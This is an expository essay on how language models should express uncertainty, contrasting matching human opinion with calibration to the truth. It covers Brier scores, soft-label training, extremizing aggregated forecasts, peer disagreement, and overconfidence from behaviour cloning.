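# Matching human uncertainty versus being calibrated to the truth

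## What it means to match human uncertainty and to be calibrated to the truth

A language model can attach a probability to a claim, as a weather forecaster does. We can judge that probability by how well it matches how sure or how divided people are about the claim, or by how well it matches how often claims given that probability turn out true. The two standards require different probabilities when the model is better or worse informed than those people.

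Computer scientists don't know whether a computer can always tell quickly if two networks are the same network drawn differently, a problem called graph isomorphism. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a power of the network's size. P is the class of problems that can be solved this quickly, so the open question is whether graph isomorphism is in P. In *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, Gasarch reported a 2018 poll of the field. Among the 98 people who answered this question and also believed that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems with easily checked solutions have no quick method of solution), 56 said no and 42 said yes, or about 57% to 43%.

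Suppose a model answers "no, 60%". The same number could mean three different things. It could be the share of complexity theorists who say no. It could be the probability that "no" is correct, in the sense that answers given with 60% confidence are right six times in ten. Or it could express a slight lean toward "no" based on almost no evidence.

### The human view

The human view of a question is the share of relevant people who give each answer, or the average of the probabilities they state, depending on which is available. These can differ a lot. If ten specialists each put 60% on "no" and vote accordingly, the vote share for "no" is 100% but the average probability is 60%. A vote share doesn't show how sure each person was. In Gasarch's poll 88% of respondents said P ≠ NP, while the complexity theorist Ryan Williams put only 80% on it, according to the blog post *predicting when pnp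 is resolved* (2019). *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) documents the same gap in labels for images of digits, where annotators could mark themselves unsure. Some images received conflicting labels although nobody ticked "unsure", and others received the same label from everybody although a few annotators had doubts.

The human view that a model would copy also depends on whose opinions count. Gasarch asked whether P = BPP, meaning whether fast algorithms that use randomness can always be replaced by fast ones that don't. All 13 people who answered this question in his previous poll said yes, but only 61 of 94 did in 2018. One explanation he offers is that more non-experts answered the second time.

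Matching human uncertainty means assigning each answer the probability it has in the human view. On graph isomorphism, that is 0.57 for "no" and 0.43 for "yes", so a model that assigns 0.90 to "no" departs from the human view by 0.33.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model is calibrated to the truth if, of the claims to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true, regardless of what people believe. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) gives the example of a miscalibrated model that forecasts rain at 90% when it rains on only 70% of those days. A single question can't show whether a model is calibrated. If a model gives 60% to the claim that graph isomorphism is in P, a proof either way won't show whether the 60% was well calibrated. Checking that requires many claims to which the model gave 60%.

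Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. Suppose three forecasters judge 100 claims, 60 of which are true. Anna says 60% for every claim. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which claims to believe. Ben sorts the claims into two piles of 50. He says 90% for each claim in the first pile, where 45 are true, and 30% for each claim in the second, where 15 are true. He is calibrated too, but he also has discrimination, meaning that his probabilities separate true claims from false ones. Carla makes the same two piles but says 100% for the first and 0% for the second, so she discriminates as well as Ben but is poorly calibrated.

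The Brier score measures all this on one scale, as the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 60% for all 100 claims | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 90% for one pile, 30% for the other | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
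| Carla | 100% for one pile, 0% for the other | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The two middle columns add up to the last, following the decomposition in *Calibeating* (2022). Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the claims came true. Refinement is the Brier score after replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency. Anna's 0.24 is the baseline because a forecaster who always states the base rate q scores q(1 − q), as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes. Ben and Carla both have a refinement 0.09 below that baseline, and this difference is their discrimination. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) similarly describes discrimination as the advantage of the best recalibrated forecast over the base rate. Carla still scores better than Anna despite being miscalibrated.

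*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) measures discrimination a second way, using the average forecast for claims that proved true and the average for claims that proved false. Ben's averages are 0.75 and 0.375. Carla's are further apart, at 0.75 and 0.125, though she knows nothing that Ben doesn't. Forecasters can raise this measure just by exaggerating, so the 0.09 is the better guide to how much they know.

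The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its actual probability. The idea is an old one: *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the definition to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. To see why the Brier score qualifies, let p be the forecaster's actual probability and x the one it states. The expected score is

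p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on x, and it is zero only when x = p. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. Not every reasonable-looking score is lowest in expectation at x = p. Under the absolute difference, stating 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.48 and stating 1.0 gives 0.40, so a forecaster would do better by claiming certainty.

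None of these definitions refers to the human view. If experts split 60/40 on each of 100 questions, and a model assigns 60% probability to the majority answer each time, the model matches human uncertainty on every question. It is also calibrated if the majority is right on about 60 of them. It is underconfident if the majority is right on 85, and overconfident if the majority is right on 45.

### Two readings of one distribution

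A text classifier takes an input, such as a sentence, and assigns a probability to each possible label. Researchers judge these probabilities, called the predictive distribution, by two different standards: whether they match human uncertainty and whether they are calibrated to the truth. Because both standards apply to the same distribution, research on language processing conflated them for some years. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) distinguished them.

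One reading takes the distribution as model confidence. Write f(k; x) for the probability that the model gives label k on input x, δ(x) for the label with the highest probability, and π(x) for that highest probability. The requirement, for every q between 0 and 1, is

Pr( Y = δ(X) | π(X) = q ) = q.

A model is calibrated if, among all the inputs where its top label gets probability q, that label is correct a fraction q of the time. Of 100 predictions at 0.9, 90 should be correct. Since few predictions share exactly the same probability, researchers usually sort them into bins and average the gap between accuracy and predicted probability over the bins, which gives the expected calibration error.

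The other reading takes the distribution as human label variation, the spread of labels that different people would choose. The requirement, for every label k on each single input x, is

Pr( Y = k | X = x ) = f(k; x).

The left side is now the fraction of annotators in some population who would pick label k for this input. Testing this requires several annotations per input and a measure of the distance between the human and model distributions. Total variation distance, for example, is 0.33 when humans split 57/43 and the model predicts 90/10. Baan and colleagues list several obstacles to such tests: most datasets record one annotation per input, it is unclear how many would be enough, careless labelling looks like honest disagreement, and a population's overall split may not match the split in any group within it.

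The confidence requirement only has to hold on average over many inputs and for the top label, whereas the label-variation requirement has to hold for every label on each input. Everyday explanations of calibration don't distinguish the two. Baan and colleagues quote Desai and Durrett's explanation that an event with a 70% probability "should occur 70% of the time". The "event" could be that the model's answer is correct, or that an annotator picks a particular label.

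Blurring the two requirements does little harm if "correct" just means "agrees with an annotator drawn at random". A model that meets the label-variation requirement on every input then also meets the confidence requirement, because wherever it gives its top label 0.6, six annotators in ten agree with it. The reverse doesn't hold, since Anna's constant 60% can be right on average while people are unanimous on some inputs and evenly split on others. The blurring becomes harmful when there is a fact beyond the labels and "correct" means agreeing with that fact, as in graph isomorphism. It is less clear what that fact would be for the emotion in a piece of text, one of the subjective tasks that Baan and colleagues mention, and matching people may be the only possible aim there.

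Baan and colleagues argue that relying on one distribution both to match human uncertainty and to be calibrated to the truth is limiting. Their test case is a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability. Gasarch's poll contains an example. He asked whether a fast quantum algorithm for satisfiability, a standard hard problem in NP, would make a certain hierarchy of complexity classes collapse, and 40 people said yes and 40 said no. A model that knew opinion in the field perfectly would answer 50%, but so would a model that had never encountered the question and was guessing. A reader who sees only the number cannot tell whether people in the field disagree or the model is ignorant, and so cannot tell whether to study the dispute or consult a better source.

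Statisticians draw a similar distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the modelling and shrinks with more data or better methods, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is in the data itself and does not shrink. Baan and colleagues classify model confidence as epistemic and label variation as aleatoric. This suits an ambiguous sentence, which readers will continue to interpret differently. It suits an open conjecture much less well, because the experts' 57/43 split on graph isomorphism also reflects ignorance, which a proof would remove. Baan and colleagues would use the predictive distribution to represent human variation and get the model's confidence from elsewhere, such as a separate module that learns to predict the model's errors.

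Measurements on recent models suggest that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to human uncertainty. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared the spread of 13 models' predictive distributions with human uncertainty on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging whether a sentence follows from an image. The median rank correlation was 0.235 for text and 0.147 for images, where 1 would mean that models and people ranked the items by uncertainty in the same order. These correlations don't show whether a model's uncertainty predicts its own errors.

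### Four cases

Here, a model is better informed than people about a question when it has relevant information that the human view does not reflect, and less informed when the human view reflects relevant information that the model lacks. Both can be true of the same question, but cases where only one is true are easier to think about.

| | Example | Matching human uncertainty gives | Calibration to the truth asks for |
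| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model knows more, people divided | It holds a sound disproof of a conjecture on which experts differ | A middling probability | Close to 0% for the conjecture |
| Model knows more, people confident | 90 people in 100 say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | 90% for a falsehood | Close to 0% |
| Model knows less, people confident | It never learned a specialist result that every expert knows | Near-certainty, whatever the model answers | The rate at which its guesses on such matters prove right |
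| Model knows less, people divided | Experts split over observations that postdate its training | The experts' current split | Probabilities that hold up given the older evidence alone |

Until recently, a model with a proof that no human had was hypothetical. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that in July 2026 a mathematician employed at Anthropic used one of the company's models to find an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem in algebraic geometry. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain hard problems can't be solved much faster than by trying nearly every possible solution. Specialists had disagreed about the hypothesis, although Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes it as long assumed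 true. The blog post *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) called its standing "less clear", and The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams was a long-time sceptic, while his colleague Ramamohan Paturi was surprised by the news. Both are helping to organise an independent review. Until it reports, the claim that a model has a disproof itself deserves a probability, and people outside the review have little means of checking it.

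The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model which only reproduces human answers can be no better informed than the people who gave them. This limit would matter in the Great Wall row, where the figure of 90 in 100 is invented for illustration.

Graph isomorphism also provides an example of a specialist result. Experts know that László Babai found a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for the problem, which is only a little slower than the polynomial time required for P. A model that was never trained on Babai's result but writes in an expert's assured tone will sound just as certain about whatever running time it makes up.

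Experts' views on dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, seem to have shifted in response to evidence that a model may not have seen. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) polled 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society in 2025. Of these, 25.9% favored a field that varies over time and 24.0% a cosmological constant. A year earlier, the figures were 16% and 38% among 85 scientists at a conference in Copenhagen. DESI, a large survey of galaxies, released new results between the two polls, and Afshordi and colleagues think these may have contributed to the shift. The size of their effect is unclear because the later poll was open to anyone online and the two groups of respondents were very different. A model with no data from after the Copenhagen conference could at best reproduce the older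 split.

A model that matches human uncertainty is limited to what people already know when it is better informed than they are, and it can sound too sure when it is worse informed. Using its own probabilities instead avoids both problems if those probabilities are good, but can lead to confidence that nobody can check.

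## What human agreement and disagreement say about the truth

When many people agree on something, they are usually right, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. Condorcet published this argument in 1785, and it is the main argument for making a model match people, because a model that copies a large group can be far more reliable than any one member. Because people tend to split on hard questions, a model that also copies the spread of their answers will be unsure on roughly the right questions.

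The 98% figure depends on the 101 people judging independently. If they all learned the answer from one textbook, together they are only as reliable as the textbook. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, treats the wisdom of a crowd as an empirical matter that depends on who is in it and how researchers elicit and combine the judgments. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weak forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more to a group of language models than a strong one that duplicates the others.

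### Three sources of human spread

Suppose 70 people in 100 answer yes and 30 answer no. What a model should conclude depends on why they split.

| Why people split | Example | Suitable probability for "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question has no single answer | Is this email polite? | 70%, as a forecast of what another reader would say |
| People hold different pieces of evidence | Does this patient have an infection, when each doctor has seen a different test? | Whatever the combined evidence supports, which is often more extreme than the average opinion |
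| Most people share an error | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Close to 0%, since the capital is Harrisburg |

Real data mix these sources of disagreement. For *VisualCheXbert* (2021), a radiologist tried to explain why labels based on chest X-rays sometimes differed from labels based on the written reports. In some cases the report reflected clinical context that a radiologist looking only at the image didn't have. In others the report may have been wrong, and label counts alone can't distinguish these cases from the first kind.

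### Training on the spread

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, while a hard label records only one answer, usually the majority's. Experiments with soft labels are the most direct evidence on whether human disagreement helps a model, but what is used as the truth differs a lot between them.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) provides good evidence that people's confusions carry information about the images they are judging. The team collected 511,400 judgments on 10,000 tiny photographs, about 51 for each, and trained eight kinds of image classifier on the resulting soft labels. They scored the classifiers against the datasets' own labels, so merely predicting the annotators' votes would not have been enough to raise their accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on images like those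 in training, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images chosen to be unlike them, such as zebras that counted as horses. The classifiers also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Some of the gain in such experiments could come from new votes correcting mistakes in the old labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separated the two effects. Its 480 annotators labelled images of digits, with about six annotators per image. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and others came from a program that blends two digits into one ambiguous shape. The researchers trained small networks on the original labels, then on the majority of the new votes, and then on the full spread of votes, known as soft labels. On the blended digits that annotators labelled unanimously,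 the majority labels added 9 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the soft labels added another 4 to 7. On MNIST, where the original labels were already good, the gain was smaller and nearly all of it came from the soft labels.

MNIST's original labels also provide a truth independent of the annotators' opinions, because they record which digit the writer intended. Someone may intend a 7 that most readers see as a 1. On the images that divided the annotators, the most capable of the three networks recovered the original label 72.5% of the time after training on original labels and 69.8% after training on the annotators' majority votes. After training on soft labels, it did so 73.7% or 74.7% of the time, depending on how the researchers weighted "unsure" answers. All three networks recovered the original label more often after training on soft labels than on original labels, although some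 of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Training on the annotators' disagreement seems to help a little in recovering the writer's intention, but training on their majority vote alone doesn't reliably help.

The blended digits came with soft labels from another model. The new human majority differed from that model's label on about a third of the images. On the contested images, the most capable network scored 88.0% against the model's labels when trained on them, but only 56.3% against the human majority. A network trained on human soft labels scored 59.4% against the model's labels and 65.1% against the human majority. Nobody wrote these digits, so there is no intended digit to show which labels were right. The result shows only that this method of generating soft labels is a poor substitute for asking people.

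Experiments on language show how much a model's evaluation depends on the reference it is compared with. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained the same network in several ways and measured its calibration error twice. One alternative to soft labels was label smoothing, which mixes a fixed amount of uniform uncertainty into every hard label.

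| Training labels | Error against the majority vote | Error against all 100 annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| Majority vote with 30% smoothing | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Soft labels | 9.8% | 3.1% |

The two columns use slightly different formulas, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Soft labels look nearly three times worse than hard labels in one column and nearly three times better in the other. If annotators split 62/25/13 and the model predicts exactly those proportions, scoring against the majority vote counts it as underconfident. Smoothing improves the overall match but gives the network no information about which sentences are ambiguous. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.64 with soft labels and at most 0.49 with any amount of smoothing.

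Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found a similar reversal in temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence. It divides a network's raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. In an artificial example, one group of inputs had a 70/30 split, but the training data recorded only the 70% answer. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the error against randomly drawn labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. On ChaosNLI, the error against random annotators was 10.6% when a network was scaled to majority votes and 3.2% when it was scaled to the full spread of votes. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, reports a gap in the same direction in all nine combinations of model and dataset, although the models were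 small and some performed little better than chance.

Learning the spread of opinions doesn't require many opinions about each item. Tao and colleagues did just as well with a single randomly chosen annotation per example. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found the same in training, where labels drawn from individual annotators gave a calibration error of 1.9%, the same as soft labels, compared with 8.2% for majority votes. This suggests that a language model could learn how divided people are from texts that each express only one opinion.

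Older work with experts is less favourable to soft labels. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (Koller, Kauermann and Zhu, 2022) used satellite images with ten expert votes each. Soft labels reduced calibration error against the majority vote from 9.8% to 5.8%, but smoothing and temperature scaling applied to hard labels reduced it to 3.2%. Information about how the experts disagreed may therefore be unnecessary if the only goal is calibration to their majority vote.

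Tao and colleagues call a label drawn at random from the annotators the "true label". *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers "is the ground truth". In its experiments, soft labels brought models 32% closer to that distribution on average, with no significant loss of accuracy. The argument is convincing for politeness, one of the paper's tasks. It doesn't carry over to skin lesions, because a biopsy can usually show whether a lesion is malignant, though Tao and colleagues use them as an example of irreducible ambiguity. Their skin experiments can't show whether real disagreement among dermatologists reflects such ambiguity, because they simulated the disagreements from a table of typical confusions.

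A better panel's labels aren't necessarily closer to the truth either. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), radiologists regraded 50 knee X-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 4. They raised the grade of 19 of the 25 images that an archive had graded 0. They also graded higher overall, so the archive may have contained errors or the new panel may have applied a different standard. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (2021) used a more informative design, training some models on radiologists' labels and others on labels from pathology, which examines the tissue itself. It scored every model against both sets of labels, which can show whether a model has learned to predict radiologists' labels or to find cancer.

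### Why an average opinion can be too cautious

Suppose three doctors start from even odds that a patient has an infection. Each sees the result of a different test, and each result is twice as likely if the patient is infected. Every doctor says 67%, so their average is 67%. If the tests err independently, someone who saw all three results would multiply the odds and get 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. If the doctors had all read the same test result, they would still each say 67%, and 67% would be correct.

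The effect is general. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i gives, p̄ the average over n people, and Y the outcome, 1 or 0. If each person is calibrated, the covariance of Y with pᵢ equals the variance of pᵢ. The covariance of Y with p̄ is therefore the average of those variances, and the best straight-line prediction of Y from p̄ has the slope

b = average of Var(pᵢ) / Var(p̄) ≥ 1.

The slope b is at least 1 because averaging cancels some of the variation between people, so p̄ varies less than the individual forecasts. It equals 1 only if everyone always gives the same probability. If all n forecasts have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, then b = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, b is about 1.8, so when their average is 10 points above the base rate, the best straight-line estimate is about 18 points above it.

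Forecasting researchers call this correction extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give random error near the ends of the scale as another reason for it. Someone whose considered probability is 97% can err down by 20 points but up by only 3, so errors pull the average toward 50%. Taking the median avoids that problem, but it wouldn't help the three doctors, whose median is also 67%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, argue that differences in what people know often matter more than random error.

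How far to extremize depends on how much evidence people share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while an average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that teams of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, often needed almost none. The complexity theorists in Gasarch's poll read the same papers, so they are probably more like such a team than like the three doctors. Their 57/43 split therefore gives little reason to be much surer than 57%.

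Extremizing can also go wrong. The usual method raises the odds to a power greater than 1, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that choosing the power gives the analyst an extra parameter to adjust. The derivation above assumes that every forecaster is calibrated, which overconfident people are not, and its correction is right on average rather than in each case. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* describes a method that made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset, and did so more often when individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. The paper also argues for moving the average away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. A model that matches the average human probability will often be underconfident, but the average alone doesn't show by how much.

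### When most people are wrong

None of this helps if people share a false belief. The best-known collection of such cases for language models is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human baseline, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. They suggested that the larger models had learned the distribution of human text better, including its popular falsehoods. They had selected many of the questions because GPT-3, a leading model of the time, got them wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models repeated falsehoods on ordinary questions.

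TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so a model may have seen them in training. In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja also showed that simple rules could score about 80% on the original multiple-choice version without looking at the questions. A high score on that version is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a common belief from a true one. Evans and colleagues released a revised version the same year.

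Asking people to predict how others will answer can sometimes reveal that a minority is right. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for both an answer and such a prediction. They then pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

The claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if the claim were true, and that 60% would say yes if it were false, because Philadelphia is the famous city. Anyone who is unsure will then predict a figure between 60% and 90%. If people start out giving the claim a probability of two in three and update by Bayes's rule, those who lean toward yes end up at 75% and those who lean toward no end up at 33%. The first group predicts that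 82.5% of people will say yes, and the second predicts 70%. Because the claim is false, only 60% say yes, while the average prediction is 77.5%. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, so the method picks "no".

The majority is wrong here, and so is the average probability of 58% for yes. Pushing that average further from 50% would make it worse, but pushing it further from the starting probability of 67% would lower it toward the correct answer, which is no.

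Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions. Over 490 questions it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It fails when everybody holds the same false belief, because it needs a minority who know the answer and also know that most people don't. It also needs people's predictions of how others will answer. A model trained to reproduce people's answers can learn that 60% say yes without learning what they expected others to say.

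### Should a model defer when it disagrees?

Philosophers have debated what a person should do when an epistemic peer, someone equally capable, reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence. In an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. It seems that each should become much less confident and think the two answers about equally likely.

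Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) proposes that, when you disagree with someone, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have assigned beforehand to being right in a disagreement of this kind. Applied to a model that disagrees with people, this rule gives an argument for deference that has three premises.

1. Leaving aside the reasoning in dispute, people are at least as likely as the model to be right when the two disagree.
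2. The model may not use the disputed reasoning to conclude that people are the ones who made the mistake.
3. The model has no other reason to think that people made the mistake this time.

So the model should give its own answer a probability of at most 50%. If many people reached the opposing answer independently, the probability should be much lower.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim and can be false. A model may have a better record than people on a type of question, or have read evidence that they haven't. Kelly also points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that agreement among many people carries much less weight if they didn't reach their view independently, which is the same issue as in the textbook problem.

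Kelly's main objection is to premise 2. Suppose two people share evidence that justifies 20% confidence in a claim. One says 20% and the other, who has misjudged the evidence, says 80%. If each gives the other's view the same weight as their own, both end up at 50%, as though the evidence no longer mattered. Kelly thinks the person who judged it correctly has more reason to stay near 20%. The parallel claim for a model with a valid proof is that the proof supports the conclusion no matter how many people doubt it.

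Christensen answers that people who have misjudged the evidence usually feel just as sure of their reasoning. If everyone who feels sure keeps their view when others disagree, the mistaken ones will too. This seems right about how a model should set its confidence in general, because otherwise a model with a subtly invalid proof would be as entitled to ignore people as one with a valid proof. Evidence still matters. If a separate proof-checking program accepts the proof, the model has a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on the model's own disputed reasoning, and premise 3 fails.

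Christensen also considers a friend who says that each share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. It is reasonable to stay confident in your own answer here, because a share can't exceed the total, and that common-sense check doesn't depend on how anyone did the division. A model that defers to people can therefore still reject some of what they say, but only for a reason that would also have counted before the disagreement began.

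Under Elga's rule, the question is how often this model is right when it disagrees with people. Suppose people agree on the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are right on 980. The model catches 16 of their 20 errors but also wrongly disagrees with them on 2% of the other 980, or about 20, so it is right in 16 of about 36 disagreements.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
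| Model agrees | 960.4 | 4 | 964.4 |
| Model dissents | 19.6 | 16 | 35.6 |

Of every 1,000 human answers, 20 are wrong. The model dissents from 80% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones, which gives an average of 16 right dissents and 19.6 wrong ones. Only 45% of its dissents are therefore right, because human errors are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong dissents than right ones. A dissent is 40 times as likely when people are wrong, but people are right 49 times as often as they are wrong, so the odds that a dissent is right are about 0.82 to 1.

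The same model's dissents are more trustworthy where people do worse. If people were right on only 900 of the 1,000 questions and the model's rates stayed the same, it would make 80 correct dissents and 18 wrong ones, so 82% of its dissents would be right. The model's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to determine when it should defer.

The model should still take its own dissent into account, because dissent raises the chance that people are wrong on a question from 2% to 45%. If the model always gives the human answer a 98% chance of being right, its Brier score is 0.0196. If it always treats its own answer as certain, giving the human answer 0% when it dissents and 100% when it agrees, the score is 0.0236, which is worse. If it gives 55% when it dissents and 99.6% when it agrees, the score falls to about 0.0128, roughly a third lower than with a constant 98%, and it still rates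 the human answer as more likely right than wrong on all 1,000 questions.

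## When the model knows less than the people it imitates

The most direct way to make a language model answer as people do is behaviour cloning, which trains the model to give texts written by human demonstrators as high a probability as possible. Leo Gao argued in 2021 that this goes wrong when the demonstrators had information that the model lacks, because the model learns to write with a confidence that only the missing information would justify. The problem arises even if the demonstrators are neither careless nor overconfident, and it is worst when they are always right and state their answers plainly.

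### Guessing a fact and writing as if it were known

In the earlier example, a model writes like an expert on graph isomorphism but was never trained on Babai's quasipolynomial algorithm. The argument then has four steps.

1. The demonstrator relies on a fact h that the model doesn't have, in this case the algorithm's running time. The text x that the demonstrator writes depends on h.
2. The model can't observe h, so the best it can do is average over the possible values, weighting each by how probable it seems: P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), where the sum runs over the values of h.
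3. To answer a question, the model draws a text at random from P(x). Drawing a value of h from P(h) and then a text from P(x | h) would give exactly the same results.
4. P(x | h) describes how people write when they know that h is true. The model is therefore in effect guessing the running time and then writing as an expert would who had looked it up.

Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 to quasipolynomial, 0.3 to exponential and 0.2 to polynomial. The demonstrators always state the right answer without hedging, so the model has learned only to state answers that way. It writes "Babai's algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time" half the time, names one of the other two running times otherwise, and never writes that it is unsure.

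Now suppose the model faces many questions like this one and its probabilities are calibrated, so its leading candidate is right on half of them, the next on 30% and the last on 20%. An answer is right when the model happens to draw the true candidate, which has probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

The model's answers always sound certain, but 38% of them are right. If it always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one, 50% would be right, and they would sound just as certain.

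Further training on the same kind of text won't change this, because the model is already imitating as well as its information allows. The usual training objective is a proper scoring rule, so the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the best expected score. Writing "probably quasipolynomial" would make the model a worse imitator, since no demonstrator writes that.

Nobody can list all the background that goes into a piece of writing, so in practice developers can't put everything the demonstrators knew into the model's input. When they leave something out, the model fills the gap with a guess without flagging it, and the answer reads as if the model had all the information it needed.

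The same problem affects when a model seeks help. An expert seldom needs to look up a basic result, so a model that imitates the expert will seldom look it up either. This can happen even when the model and the person have the same information but differ in ability. People who are good at mental arithmetic rarely use a calculator, so a model that imitates them will use one just as rarely, even if it is bad at arithmetic.

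### The spread of answers and the tone of one answer

In the example, the model's probabilities were calibrated, but it stated each answer with more confidence than they justified. Someone who asked once would see a single confident sentence, but could find out how unsure the model was by repeating the question. In a hundred tries, it would answer "quasipolynomial" about 50 times, "exponential" about 30 times and "polynomial" about 20 times.

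The model assigns each answer a probability but leaves it out of the text, and the Brier score shows how much information this loses. If we read each flat answer as a claim of 100%, the score is 0.62. If each answer included its probability, the score would improve to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.22.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the calibration described above in real models. It tested base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training, on general text. They were remarkably well calibrated, as measured by how often a model gave each answer to an open-ended question when sampled repeatedly, counting differently worded answers with the same meaning as one.

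A calibrated spread doesn't prevent hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that calibrated language models must hallucinate at some minimum rate on certain kinds of facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) concludes from this result that better calibration alone can't eliminate the problem. The Babai example illustrates why on a small scale. If every possible output is a flat statement, a model that spreads its probability over three incompatible statements will sometimes say something false.

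### When a guess becomes evidence

A false answer can also affect what the model writes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert had been told.

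When the model has to play, it picks each box half the time, which is reasonable. It then assigns a 100% probability to finding the prize, instead of the correct 50%, because every opened box in the records contained the prize.

The mistake lies in how the model updates. Write θ for the prize's location, a for the chosen box and o for what is inside. After watching an expert, the right update is

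P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is there because an informed expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is. The model's own choice carries no such evidence, so that factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

In the theory of causation, the notation do(a) means that someone set the value a rather than observed it. Ortega and colleagues call the results of using the wrong formula "self-delusions".

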